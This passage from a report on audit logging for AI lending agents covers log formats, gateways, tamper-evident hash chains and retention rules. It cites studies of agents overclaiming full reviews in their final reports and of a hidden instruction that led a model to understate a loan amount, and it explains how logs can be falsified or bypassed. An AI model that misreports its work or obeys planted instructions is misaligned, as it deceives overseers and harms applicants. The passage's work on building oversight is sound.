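- an approval lapses if the agent fetches a newer credit file afterwards

Adding one timestamp to the approval record would make all of these checkable, provided the log has the other times they need.

The fields in F have to be specific. If one were just called "time", someone would wrongly conclude that the rule could be checked from a log without approval times, because every letter has a time. Even if a log has the right field, the field may be empty in some records. ⊥ describes only the log, so an auditor might still find the time of an approval in an email.

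### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

A lender can take its field names from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that gives monitoring tools a common format. Its basic unit, the span, suits an agent's loop well because it records one operation, with a start, an end and a link to the operation that triggered it.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for model calls require each record to include the operation name and the provider, and the requested model if it is available. They recommend recording the model that responded, the temperature, the reason for stopping and the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). But the prompt, the output, the operator's instructions and the tool descriptions are "opt-in", so software that follows the conventions records them only if someone turns this on.

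Because of that default, the duplicated car loan in the loan case would appear in a field that is off unless the lender turns it on. The field holds the model's input messages, which include the result of the tool call in OpenTelemetry's example about the weather in Paris. OpenTelemetry explains the default by warning that messages are likely to contain personal data and that tool descriptions can be large. It also lets monitoring tools shorten messages, so a lender that turns on the field should check that its tool isn't cutting off long credit files.

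OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds fields for the agent's name, identifier and version, and for the data source it used. Its listed operations include invoking an agent, retrieving documents and executing a tool, but not asking a person for approval. Ren and colleagues note that the conventions also have no field for the date that an input describes. The same researchers cite work in which records based on current conventions were far more useful for detecting a failure than for finding where it began.

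The conventions are also still officially in "Development". In May, the database company Greptime (2026) found no public timeline for a stable version. Names have already changed, including the provider field, which was "gen_ai.system" and is now "gen_ai.provider.name". An investigator who searches old and new logs for only one name will miss the records that use the other, so the lender should store the version of the conventions with each record. The project has since moved this work to a separate repository, according to OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved*, and in August the software company TrueFoundry still described the conventions there as in development.

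### The Agent Audit Trail draft

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format designed for audits from the start. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF's tracker listed the March version as an individual draft with no publication stream or responsible director. The August version gives "Standards Track" as its intended status, but that is Sharif's aim. The draft is not a standard, and it expires on February 19, 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

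The draft has twelve mandatory fields, including the agent's identity and version, the type of action and the outcome. It handles failed attempts better than OpenTelemetry does. An outcome can be "success", "failure", "timeout", "denied" or "escalated", and a denied action can have a list of coded reasons.

Sharif also requires each record to state whether the system wrote it before, during or after the action. A denial logged afterwards is poor evidence that a check stopped anything, so denials need a record written beforehand. In a high-risk system, any action that changes something outside the agent, such as sending a message, also needs a record written beforehand. The lender would write one record when it authorised the refusal letter and a second when it sent the letter.

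Other choices are harder to defend for lending. The draft makes the model's identifier optional. It has events for an agent escalating a case and for a person overriding the agent, but none for a person simply agreeing, so an ordinary approval has no obvious place. Most seriously, Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in the records. Arguments and results appear only as hashes, short codes computed from the data. Firms may keep the data in a separate system linked by the record's identifier, but they don't have to, and without that system the log could not reveal the duplicated loan.

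A lender should not rely on the draft for legal advice either. The August version still gives August 2026 as the start date of the EU's logging duty, which the legislature had already postponed. It also describes ISO/IEC 24970, the planned standard on logging, as a standard on lifecycle processes.

### Ojewale and colleagues' lifecycle events

Ojewale and colleagues focus on the model's history rather than individual cases. Their events cover training (such as FineTuneStart), release (DeploymentCompleted), changes to settings (ServingConfigChanged) and operation (GuardrailTriggered). Three more events record human decisions: Approval, RiskWaiver (an exception to normal controls) and Attestation (a formal statement, for example that an evaluation is complete). Each of the three lists the person responsible, the reasons, the scope and any conditions.

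An Approval here authorises a dataset, a model version or a wider release, not the refusal of one applicant. As Nian and colleagues point out, the scheme has no events for tool calls, retries or handovers between agents, but it does cover changes to the system, which the other formats record in less detail. A ServingConfigChanged event includes the prompt template, the model's settings and the tool configuration, so it could show that somebody altered the lender's agent the day before a run of odd refusals.

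| | OpenTelemetry | Sharif | Ojewale and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and completions | Full text, if switched on | Optional hashes | Hashes or redacted summaries, with pointers to fuller logs |
| Tool results | In later prompts, if switched on | Hashes | No event type |
| Approval of one case | Not among the listed operations | Escalations and overrides only | No event type |
| Blocked attempts | Not among the listed operations | "Denied", with optional reasons | GuardrailTriggered |
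| Versions | Model and agent | Agent; model optional | Model, data, prompt template and settings |
| Status | In development | Individual proposal | Research prototype |

None of the three would be enough for the loan case on its own. OpenTelemetry with message content switched on is probably the most practical choice, because it can record the evidence that matters most. The lender would then add its own fields for approvals and blocked attempts, perhaps using Sharif's outcomes, and keep a separate version history like the one Ojewale and colleagues propose.

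### Full copies, selections and references

Saving everything raises the privacy and volume concerns that Cobbe and colleagues describe, but a lender cannot know in advance which details will matter. Ojewale and colleagues prefer metadata to raw text and want logs to contain as little personal information as possible. Nian and colleagues suggest selective recording, redaction and encryption to limit intrusions on privacy, but concede that they haven't established which of these leaves enough detail for an audit.

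It is safest to keep or drop whole events. A lender could reasonably drop the results of harmless calls, such as looking up a branch's opening hours, and keep the complete result of any call that contributes to a refusal. Keeping only some fields of a result is riskier. An engineer might log only the credit file's total because the agent uses nothing else, and the log would then show 1,440 with no sign of a duplicate.

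Much of the volume comes from repetition, because each new prompt in a run contains most of the previous one. If a run makes 20 requests and each adds 2,000 words, saving every prompt in full takes 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420,000 words, while saving each new piece once takes 40,000. Each completion's record can then list references to the pieces in the order the model received them, along with anything the harness removed. References also let the lender keep sensitive content in a store with tighter access than the log.

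A reference in a record needs to identify the data that the agent received. "Stored copy F-90112" does this, as long as nobody overwrites or deletes the copy. "Credit file for applicant 88213" would lead an investigator to the current file, which has been corrected since the agent used it.

Storing a hash, a code computed from the data, alongside a copy lets a reviewer check that the copy, or a prompt rebuilt from its pieces, matches what the model received. The same data always produces the same hash, and changing one digit produces a different one. Hashes can also link successive records, which makes later changes detectable.

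A hash alone cannot show what the data contained or whether it was correct. Suppose the lender kept only the hash of the credit file, and the bureau has since removed the duplicate. The lender fetches the file again and gets a different hash. The cause could be the missing duplicate, an updated balance or just a new date. If the bureau had kept its original response, the lender could use the hash to confirm that the response was the same, but the lender would then depend on another company to preserve the evidence for its own decision.

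Hashing also does little to protect the privacy of values that are easy to guess. Nobody can work backwards from a hash to a long credit file, but anyone with the log could find a monthly income by hashing every whole number up to 20,000 and seeing which hash matches.

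## Capturing every action across agents, suppliers and approvers

Once a lender has chosen its log fields, it still has to decide which software fills them in. The agent can write its own account of what it did. The harness can record each step while carrying it out. A gateway, a separate program between the agent and its tools, can record the calls that pass through it. The system behind each tool can record the requests it receives, though in the loan case that system may belong to another company, such as the credit bureau.

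| Recording point | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own account | The agent's stated reasons and the steps it mentions | Steps the agent omits or misreports |
| Harness | Prompts, completions, tool calls, results and retries | Events inside the tool's system; anything the harness drops |
| Gateway | Tool calls, with arguments, results and blocked attempts | Prompts, memory and summaries; calls that take another route |
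| Tool's own system | The request that arrived and its effect | Why the agent made the request and how it used the answer |

### The agent's own account

Agents often describe their work inaccurately, even when nobody gives them a reason to. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five jobs that involved reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit of a billing service. They then compared each agent's final report with its tool calls, counting a file as covered if even one line unique to it had reached the model. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file uncovered in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the report misleadingly claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents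 that covered every file.

An honest summary also leaves out most of the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 real coding sessions and found that the agent's final report mentioned about one action in eleven. The average session had around 60 tool calls, and few developers would want to read about all of them, so the omissions are not necessarily a fault, but they make the report a poor basis for an audit. When an agent's actions departed further from its original plan, its report also resembled that plan more closely.

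Neither study covers lending, but an agent in the loan case could truthfully write "I checked the credit file and applied the policy limit", and that sentence would not help anyone find the duplicated payment.

### Checking the harness against a second record

The harness is the best single place to record an agent's actions, because it handles both the prompt and the tool's result. Its log can still be incomplete, for example when an agent hands part of a job to subagents. Smyth and colleagues had to collect subagents' session records separately because the command-line tools they tested stored them in different ways.

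*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), a set of tests for financial agents that also covers the replay of past decisions, shows how checking whether records agree across repeated runs of the same case can fail. In September, two small models completed 48 runs on invented cases that involved reconciling figures. Khatchadourian then deleted tool calls from the stored records but left the decisions unchanged. One version removed the first call of each run, and another removed every call.

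The agreement scores stayed perfect because the same calls were missing from every repeat. The damaged records also passed a format check, since an empty list of calls is valid. A check for the names of required tools flagged 24 of the 48 damaged records in each version. In the other 24 runs, the prompt already contained the figures, so the calls were optional and the check did not cover them. Khatchadourian also had a separate record of each completed call from the dispatcher, the part of the harness that runs the tools. Comparing the dispatcher's record with the other record revealed all 48 omissions and raised no false alarms on the intact records.

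But both records came from the same running program, so the comparison would have missed a fault that kept a call out of both. A lender can check the log more independently against the credit bureau's list of the files it supplied, or against the bureau's monthly bill. If the bureau charged for a file on application 20417 and the harness log has no request for it, the log is incomplete.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, build this kind of independence into a proposal for the IETF. The user's system, the agent and the outside service each record their own side, so the service records the request as it arrived, not as the agent reported it. The proposal is an early draft, and the May version was due to expire on November 19.

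### What a gateway adds

A gateway gives the lender a second record that the lender controls, and it can stop tool calls as well as record them. Nian and colleagues report results for Aegis, a gateway that two of them helped to build. Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, scans the arguments for signs of risk and applies the firm's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and records the arguments, the output, the time and the decision.

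Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call across 1,000 consecutive calls, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond, so a lender would hardly notice the delay. Aegis also stopped all 48 attacks in a test set the researchers built.

False alarms could be a bigger nuisance. Aegis wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). At that rate, a lender handling 1,000 applications a day with seven tool calls each would get 84 false alarms a day, each needing a person's attention or a retry. The harmless calls in the test were ordinary operations such as database queries and file reads, so the rate in lending could be higher or lower.

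Aegis identifies the agent that made a call more reliably than the chain of agents and people behind it. Gateways also cannot record calls that bypass them, such as when a script contacts a tool directly. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe this as the main practical weakness of the gateway they used in consumer finance. The lender can close many of these routes by giving the credit bureau's login details only to the gateway, so that direct requests fail.

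### Storing the record before the action happens

If the harness sends the refusal letter and crashes before recording it, the applicant has a letter but the log has no trace of it. If the harness writes a record before sending the letter, a crash partway through leaves an entry with no result. An investigator can't tell from that entry whether the letter went out, but knows to check the mail system. Guda and colleagues used this order so that a crash would show up as a call that had started but not finished.

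Arslan (2026), in *Janus*, goes further and makes the action wait. Janus is an open-source system that handles an action, such as paying out a loan, in this order:

1. The agent proposes the action, and Janus stores the proposal.
2. If the firm's rules require an answer from a person or an automatic check, Janus stores the answer when it arrives.
3. Janus decides from the stored records alone whether to permit the action, and stores the decision.
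4. Janus releases the action.
5. Janus stores the result.

"Stores" here means that the record is on disk and should survive a crash. This is how Janus differs from Aegis, according to Arslan. Aegis can hold a risky call for a person to review, but it does not wait for the record to be stored before letting the call proceed.

Janus can fully enforce the rule only when it sits between the agent and tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A firm can instead build Janus into the agent's own code. Janus then still stores its decision first, but it depends on that code to carry the decision out. If the code paid a loan despite a refusal, the log would contain the refusal, and only the payment system would have a record of the payment.

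#### Crashes, duplicates and delays

To test the design, Arslan killed the program that coordinates each run at 144 different points in one set-up and 81 in another. Each time, the run resumed and reached the same outcome as it would have without the crash. In a separate 72-hour test, Arslan killed the program that writes the log 81,033 times without corrupting the log. But when Arslan killed the main program and switched to a backup copy, one of 40 records that the system had already confirmed was missing.

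A crash during step 4 can also cause a duplicate. After restarting, Janus may have no record of whether the tool received the call, so it sends the call again. The usual remedy is to attach a unique key to each action so that the receiver can recognise a repeat and ignore it. Janus records such a key but does not yet pass it to MCP tools. A lender should insist on the key for payments, because paying out the same loan twice is expensive, while a duplicate refusal letter is merely confusing.

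Janus added little delay at low volumes. On one laptop, the median delay per step was 5.39 milliseconds when Janus handled one step at a time and 13.46 milliseconds when it handled eight at once. At 256 at once, the median rose to 65.90 milliseconds, above Arslan's own limit of 25 milliseconds.

Making actions wait for the log also has a drawback, because the agent stops working when the log fails. Arslan quotes the opposite principle from the designer of another system, NovaFabric, who wrote that recording "must never stall or fail the agent". That may be sensible for looking up a branch's opening hours. But delaying a refusal letter or a payment by an hour does little harm compared with an action that nobody can later explain, so a lender could make only those actions wait that leave the firm or are hard to undo.

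#### A lending test, and what the record did not catch

Arslan also tested Janus on a fictional lending desk with 50 applications and a limit of €5,000 per loan. When the prompt stated the limit, the model refused every application over it, so Janus had nothing to stop. When the limit appeared only in the firm's policy, the model approved six loans over it. An ordinary agent paid out all six, but Janus stopped them.

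A simple automatic check of the amount stopped the payments, and Arslan concedes that an ordinary agent with the same three-line rule would have stopped them too. Janus added a record of each refusal, with its inputs and reasons, that an outsider could check later.

The check also depended on the amount the agent declared. In one application for €40,000, a hidden instruction led the model to declare €4,000. In a further test, where the agent approved every application, Janus paid the €4,000 because it was within the limit. Janus would have the same weakness in the loan case. It would have stored the 45% ratio, the approval and the decision in the correct order before anyone sent the letter, but the refusal would still have been wrong.

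### Tying an approval to one exact action

A system can easily record an approval but attach it to the wrong thing. While designing the lending test, Arslan found that Janus tied a person's approval to the agent's current attempt at a step, but not to the content of that step. An agent could request approval for a payment of 100, change the amount to 1,000,000 while the request was pending, and then use the approval for the larger sum.

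Janus's own audit missed the fault because it checked each record separately. Each was valid, since a person had approved something and the payment had an approval. Arslan found the fault only by comparing the amount in the question with the amount in the payment. Arslan's first fix left five other ways to get the same result, which later versions closed.

The same thing could happen in the loan case without bad intent. Suppose an employee approves a draft refusal that gives high debt as the reason. The agent then fetches a newer credit file and redrafts the refusal with low income as the reason. If the log ties the approval only to application 20417, the approval will appear to cover the second draft. The lender should store the approved text, or a hash of it, with the approval and configure the harness to send only text that matches.

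An accurate record of an approval can still fail to show how little the approver knew. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) gives the example of an approval screen that says "Update customer record" when the agent is about to change a live database directly. With several agents, the screen may show the first agent's general aim but omit the actions that the others will take as a result. The lender therefore needs to link the approval to the screen the approver saw and to every action that relied on it.

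### What the harness throws away

When a harness shortens a long prompt (compaction), it often replaces older messages with a summary. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests in which the summaries kept an average of only 17% of the user's constraints. It also cites evidence that, in coding tasks, replacing old tool results with placeholders worked as well as summarising them and cost less. Placeholders are also better for investigators because they show where something is missing.

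The applicant might have attached a note saying "my car loan sometimes appears twice on my credit file". If the harness summarised the attachments as "applicant wants to renovate a kitchen", the warning would never reach the agent. A log of the final prompt would correctly show what the agent was given, but not that the lender had received the warning and lost it. To preserve that evidence, the harness has to store the full text from before each compaction, the summary that replaced it and a link between the two.

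When an agent's memory system merges old memories into new ones, it can keep a claim but drop the limits on its use. Shah and Kathrotia describe tests in which this happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. For example, a lender's agent might store "monthly debts: 1,440, unconfirmed" in January and find only "monthly debts: 1,440" in March.

Handovers between agents can also hide errors and doubts. In *EAIR* (2026), an AI auditor examined 100 records of agents working together in seven software frameworks. Across frameworks, the first agent's error or doubt repeatedly disappeared at the handover, and the next agent treated the information as established fact.

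#### Restoring an earlier state

When something goes wrong, a harness may return to an earlier point and try again. This does not undo actions that have already taken effect, such as an email the agent has sent. If the harness also deletes the abandoned attempt from its history, it removes evidence of what the agent did. The lender should keep its log outside the history that the harness rewinds, and record which actions had taken effect before the rewind.

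Even an exact copy of the prompt may not record everything that influenced the model, because the server that runs it may save time by keeping intermediate results from text it has already processed. In one study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, results left over from an abandoned attempt changed a decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the abandoned text was no longer in the prompt. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly in sessions that stay open after the abandoned attempt. Suppliers that rent out models over the internet often hide this stored state, so the lender can record only that it was unknown. The lender can also have the harness start a fresh session after every restoration.

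Shah and Kathrotia compared logging methods in 240 test runs, half of which contained a deliberate fault. A log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7% of the faults. A log that also covered every point where the harness moved, rewrote or restored information revealed 98.3%, with no false alarms. These records averaged about half a kilobyte each, not counting the stored text they pointed to, and each typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond to create.

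The comparison favours the fuller log because the researchers chose faults that occur at exactly the points it covers. The 98.3% figure probably won't hold for unplanned faults. The weakness of a tool-only log is easier to believe, since a gateway doesn't record the harness summarising a document.

### One case number across every system

Complete records in every system are of little use if nobody can tell which entries belong together. In a mortgage decision, for example, the agents that check credit, income and property might each log to their own database, with the final decision stored in a fourth and no entry linked to the one that led to it. If one log contains a preliminary debt-to-income ratio of 32% and another contains a verified ratio of 35%, an investigator cannot tell from the figures alone which one the decision used.

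Guda and colleagues encountered the problem in a real system that used agents to check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The tools' logs were good enough for debugging but omitted the case number that the firm used for its decisions, so an auditor who started from a case could not reliably find the tool calls behind it.

The team then required every tool call to carry the case number, which it said took more than better logging. Tools built without a field for the number could not accept it, so the team had to change, retest and revalidate every existing tool. Afterwards, internal auditors could use a case number to find the full chain of calls for that case. The firm's records are confidential, so the evidence is the team's own account. Its lesson about how much work this took is still credible, and it suggests asking for the field before anyone builds the tool.

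A case number groups records but does not put them in order or show which caused which. If the lender's agent fetched two credit files for application 20417, both requests carry the same case number, and an investigator still has to find out which file supplied the 1,440. The case number therefore adds to the run and event identifiers that each record already carries, and does not replace them:

| Identifier | What it links | In the loan case |
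|---|---|---|
| Case number | Everything about one application, including later runs and letters | 20417 |
| Trace identifier | Every step of one run, across agents and companies | The January assessment |
| Reference to the earlier event | A step and whatever led to it | The ratio and the credit file that supplied its figures |

Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose sending such identifiers with each request, for example in the header of a web request, along with the identities of the actor and the person or firm it is acting for. An existing web standard already carries trace identifiers this way, but it would have to be extended to cover identity and permission. The letter-writing agent in the loan case could then pass the identifiers to the email company, whose delivery record would point back to the refusal.

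Guda and colleagues also number the records within each case, so that a gap in the numbers reveals a record that somebody deleted later. A step that nobody recorded leaves no gap, because the system assigns a number only when it writes a record. A record filed under the wrong case leaves no gap in the right one either. The lender still needs the comparison with the tool's own records to catch these errors.

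### When several companies hold the record

A lender may buy its agent from a software vendor, which in turn rents a language model from a supplier. In that arrangement the evidence on application 20417 could be spread out like this:

| Company | What it is likely to hold |
|---|---|
| Model supplier | The prompts it received, the model version that answered and any stored state on its servers |
| Software vendor | The assembled prompts, tool results, summaries and harness settings |
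| Lender | The application, the policy, the approval and the final decision |
| Credit bureau | The file it sent and any later correction |

The lender is accountable to the applicant, but in this arrangement it has neither the credit file with the duplicated payment nor the prompt that contained it. Nian and colleagues note that firms often copy an agent's output into reports, emails and ticketing systems, which can remove details of its origin. Researchers can sometimes identify which agent wrote a passage without logs, but they can't recover a credit file this way if nobody saved it.

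Some separation between the lender's and the model supplier's records is deliberate. Guda and colleagues sent the outside model only selected fields, with names and other personal details removed or replaced by codes. The list matching codes to people stayed in the firm's own controlled environment. This protects applicants, but it also means nobody can identify them from the supplier's log alone. If the lender deletes the list while the log still exists, it can no longer match the log's entries to applicants.

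*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a more extreme version in China's national system for identifying agents. One public agency logs which agent's reference it disclosed, and another logs which reference it matched to an identity. No single party, not even an oversight body, can combine the two logs into a complete trail, because that party would then hold both halves of the secret. The paper suggests letting an oversight body demand and compare both logs under legal safeguards. This is easier for a lender, which can arrange by contract for someone to have that right.

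The contract with the software vendor should cover at least these points:

- **Content.** The vendor records full prompts, completions and tool results, the text that the harness removed, and every blocked or repeated attempt.
- **Identifiers.** Every record includes the lender's case number and the trace identifier, and the vendor passes both to any other company that can accept them.
- **Delivery.** The vendor sends the records to storage that the lender controls while the run is in progress or soon after. A right to request copies later is weaker, because the vendor may have deleted them, gone out of business or become the other side in a dispute.
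- **Retention.** Until delivery is complete, the vendor deletes nothing without the lender's agreement, and it suspends deletion altogether when an applicant complains.
- **Changes.** The vendor gives notice before it changes the model, the prompts, the tools or the way the harness shortens text.
- **Subcontractors.** The vendor obtains matching terms from the model supplier, including the exact version that answered each request and the supplier's own reference for it.
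- **Access.** The lender's auditors and supervisors can examine the records and question someone who understands them.

A small lender may not get all of this, especially from a large model supplier with standard terms. It then has to record what it can where data enters and leaves its own systems. If the vendor's agent fetches credit files through the lender's gateway, the lender has its own copy of every file, whatever the vendor keeps. It can capture approvals and outgoing letters the same way. It still wouldn't have the prompts and summaries inside the vendor's harness, so it could find the duplicated payment in its copy of the file but could not show that the agent had read the file correctly. Unless the vendor agrees to supply those records, the lender should reconsider letting the agent draft refusals.

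## Protecting and keeping the record

A lender can record every step correctly and still lose the evidence later. Suppose the refused applicant in the loan case complains, and an employee quietly changes the account number on one of the two car loan entries in the log. The log now shows two separate loans of 240, which makes the refusal look correct.

The lender can make such an edit harder but cannot rule it out, because somebody has to administer the computer that holds the log. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, consider it impractical to stop a dishonest keeper of digital records from altering or destroying them, so they aim instead for tamper-evident logs, in which tampering can be detected. Suppliers sometimes promise a "tamper-proof" log, which Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, treats as a claim no evidence can establish.

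### Four levels of protection

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a log on a scale from 0 to 3:

| Level | How it works | What the employee must do to hide the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Staff can change any entry | Change the entry |
| 1, append-only | The storage software accepts new entries but won't delete or reorder old ones | Get around the storage software |
| 2, hash-chained | Each entry has a code that depends on every earlier entry | Also recompute the code of that entry and every later one |
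| 3, signed | The holder of a private key signs entries or batches of entries | Also obtain the private key |

Most agent software is near the bottom of this scale. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Thirteen kept no such record, and the other three kept just an append-only log that the framework itself wrote. A model from another company agreed with fifteen of the sixteen verdicts.

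A European bank would struggle to justify level 0. The AI Act doesn't require anyone to protect a log from changes, but Arslan notes that the EU's rules on financial firms' IT risks call for protection "against tampering, deletion, and unauthorised access". To reach level 1, a firm can buy write-once storage, which the US Rule 17a-4 accepts for brokerage firms' electronic records.

### A chain of three records

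A hash function turns data of any length into a code of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a hash of 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash, so an employee can't alter a record without changing its hash.

In a hash chain, the hash stored with each record is

h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)

where r_i is record number i and h_{i-1} is the hash stored with the record before it. The chain starts from an agreed value h_0, such as a row of zeros. Here are three records from the loan case, with invented hashes of four characters:

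| i | Record r_i | Stored hash h_i |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent requests the credit file | H(h_0, r_1) = 7c1e |
| 2 | The file arrives and lists the car loan, account 4471, twice | H(7c1e, r_2) = b24f |
| 3 | The agent computes 1,440 / 3,200 = 45% | H(b24f, r_3) = 09da |

Now the employee changes one of the account numbers in record 2 to 4482. An auditor recomputes the chain from the start. Record 1 still gives 7c1e, but record 2 gives e583 where the log has b24f, so the auditor knows something has changed. If the employee also replaced b24f with e583, record 3 would give H(e583, r_3) = 41b7, which doesn't match the logged 09da.

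To hide the edit, the employee has to replace every hash from record 2 to the end of the log. A computer can do this quickly. Arslan's software checked a log of 100 million events in 254.5 seconds, and recomputing a chain is not much more work than checking it. The chain therefore protects the log only if the employee can't replace every copy of the last hash. If an auditor wrote down 09da yesterday and the log shows 41b7 for the same record today, the log must have changed.

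A digital signature makes the record harder to falsify. Only the holder of a private key can produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An employee without the private key could recompute the hashes but could not sign them.

### What a valid chain can hide

A hash chain protects a record only from changes made after it is written. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a coding agent's harness, then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness omitted a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

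They also found gaps that nobody had created deliberately. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects any reply that contains several tool calls, and it doesn't save the reply or the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one company's model, SWE-agent's record was missing tool calls that the model had made.

Zhao uses two hypothetical cases to explain why checking the log alone can't reveal an unlogged action. In one, an agent sends two emails and logs both. In the other, it also sends a third email and doesn't log it. The log is identical in both cases, so its hashes and signatures are valid in both. Detecting the third email requires a record that the agent doesn't write, such as the mail gateway's.

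Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second, separate record. Dai and colleagues made one alteration in each of 115 records and had three people read each record. By majority vote, the readers judged 37% of the altered records to be altered, along with 10% of the originals. In a fresh set of runs, comparing records with a separate account of the traffic between harness and model exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

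A chain also doesn't show when its last records have been deleted. If the last of three records is deleted, the hashes of the first two are still correct. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited and deleted events at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. A chain alone detected the tampering at nine positions but not at the last event, because each record in their format stores the hash of the one before it, and no record follows the last.

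Sharif's draft format ends each run with a closing record that contains a hash of the whole run and, preferably, the number of records. An auditor who finds no closing record knows to ask why, although the cause may be a crash. Each chain covers only one run, so someone could delete a whole run without breaking any other chain. The draft recommends storing the closing hashes in a separate append-only system, which would expose the deletion.

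The lender is the hardest party to guard against, because it usually holds the signing key. It could rewrite the log from the beginning and sign it again, and the new log would pass every check. Arslan concedes that Janus has this weakness, since its signatures prove who wrote a log but not that the writer produced only one. A lender could also keep two versions and show them to different people. In their tests, Bindschaedler and colleagues detected none of these double histories with hash chains or hash trees until they checked against hashes stored elsewhere.

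The scale from 0 to 3 can therefore mislead, because it ranks techniques regardless of who controls the key. If an outside auditor holds the latest hash, a level 2 log can be harder for the lender to rewrite than a level 3 log whose key is held by the lender's IT department. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly says that if an organisation runs its own append-only log, outsiders still have to trust the organisation.

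### Leaving a hash with an outsider

The easiest remedy is for the lender to send the log's latest hash every evening to someone it doesn't control, such as its external auditor. If anyone later rewrote that day's log, it would no longer match the hash. The recipient can't learn anything useful about the applicants from the hash.

A timestamping authority receives a hash of the log and returns a signed statement that the hash existed at a certain time. According to *Mandato* (2026), which proposes a log timestamped this way, EU law presumes that data covered by a qualified provider's timestamp is intact. Anyone claiming that the operator altered the log after that time would have to overcome this presumption. *Mandato* adds that an auditor could verify the log's completeness without trusting the operator. Completeness here can only mean that nobody removed an entry from the chain, because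 a timestamp can't reveal an action that nobody logged.

Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their hashes on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single company controls. They estimate that publishing one hash for every 100 events costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. They recommend using a blockchain for disputes between parties who never agreed on a neutral third party. A lender and its supervisor can agree on an auditor in advance, so emailing the hash to the auditor each evening would normally be enough.

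A hash stored outside the logging system protects only the entries recorded before it was made. If the last hash was made in the evening, somebody who takes over the system at noon the next day can rewrite everything logged since then and keep adding false entries. More frequent hashes shorten the period that can be rewritten. A hash can't restore destroyed entries, so the lender needs a second full copy of the log, which the administrators of the first cannot access.

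Somebody must also check the log. Crosby and Wallach argue that a log is not tamper-evident if nobody examines it, and that its keeper can safely tamper with any part it knows will go unchecked. An auditor does not have to check everything, but the keeper must not be able to predict which parts the auditor will skip.

### Proving one record among 14,000

Suppose the lender handles 2,000 applications a day in seven steps each, producing 14,000 records. The refused applicant's lawyer wants proof that the credit file in the log is the one the lender recorded that day. With a hash chain, the lawyer would need every later record from that day, or at least the hash of each one, to recompute the final hash. Many of those records concern other applicants.

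A Merkle tree avoids this. The lender hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. With four records whose hashes are a, b, c and d, the root is

H(H(a, b), H(c, d))

To prove that record 3 belongs to this tree, the lender supplies the record and two hashes, d and H(a, b). The lawyer hashes the record to get c, combines c with d, combines the result with H(a, b), and compares the answer with the root that the auditor received that evening.

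Checking one record in a set of four takes two hashes, and each doubling of the number of records adds one. Since 2¹³ is 8,192 and 2¹⁴ is 16,384, checking one of a day's 14,000 records takes about 14 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they total 448 bytes. The lawyer can check the record without seeing anyone else's data.

In 2009, Crosby and Wallach adapted Merkle trees, which were already well known, to a log that keeps growing. Their design also lets the log's keeper prove efficiently that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. In a log of 80 million events, their proof for one event took 3 KB, while a hash chain might have needed 800 MB. Their prototype added 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, so even on 2009 hardware it would have logged all of the lender's events for a day in eight seconds.

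### How much to store, and for how long

If each step takes 30 KB, the lender's daily volume is

2,000 × 7 × 30 KB = 420 MB

Over 25 months, the period for which Regulation B requires American lenders to keep application records, this comes to about 320 GB, which many laptops could hold. Even if each step took ten times as much space, the total would be 3.2 TB, which fits on one ordinary hard disk, so storage is rarely the constraint. Protecting the record adds little, since Bindschaedler and colleagues' complete integrity records take 512 bytes per event, or about 7 MB a day.

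The stricter limits on how long to keep records are legal. The AI Act requires firms to keep logs for at least six months, while the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires them to erase personal data once it has served its purpose and any legal retention period has ended. Data from the same run can have different retention periods. For example, EU anti-money-laundering law requires firms to keep identification data for at least five years after the customer relationship ends, which could cover the applicant's identity check but not the agent's draft letter.

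The lender therefore needs a separate deletion date for each kind of data. With Crosby and Wallach's tree, it can mark certain records when it writes them, such as those behind refusals, and later delete the unmarked ones and prove that it deleted nothing else.

### What a full trace contains

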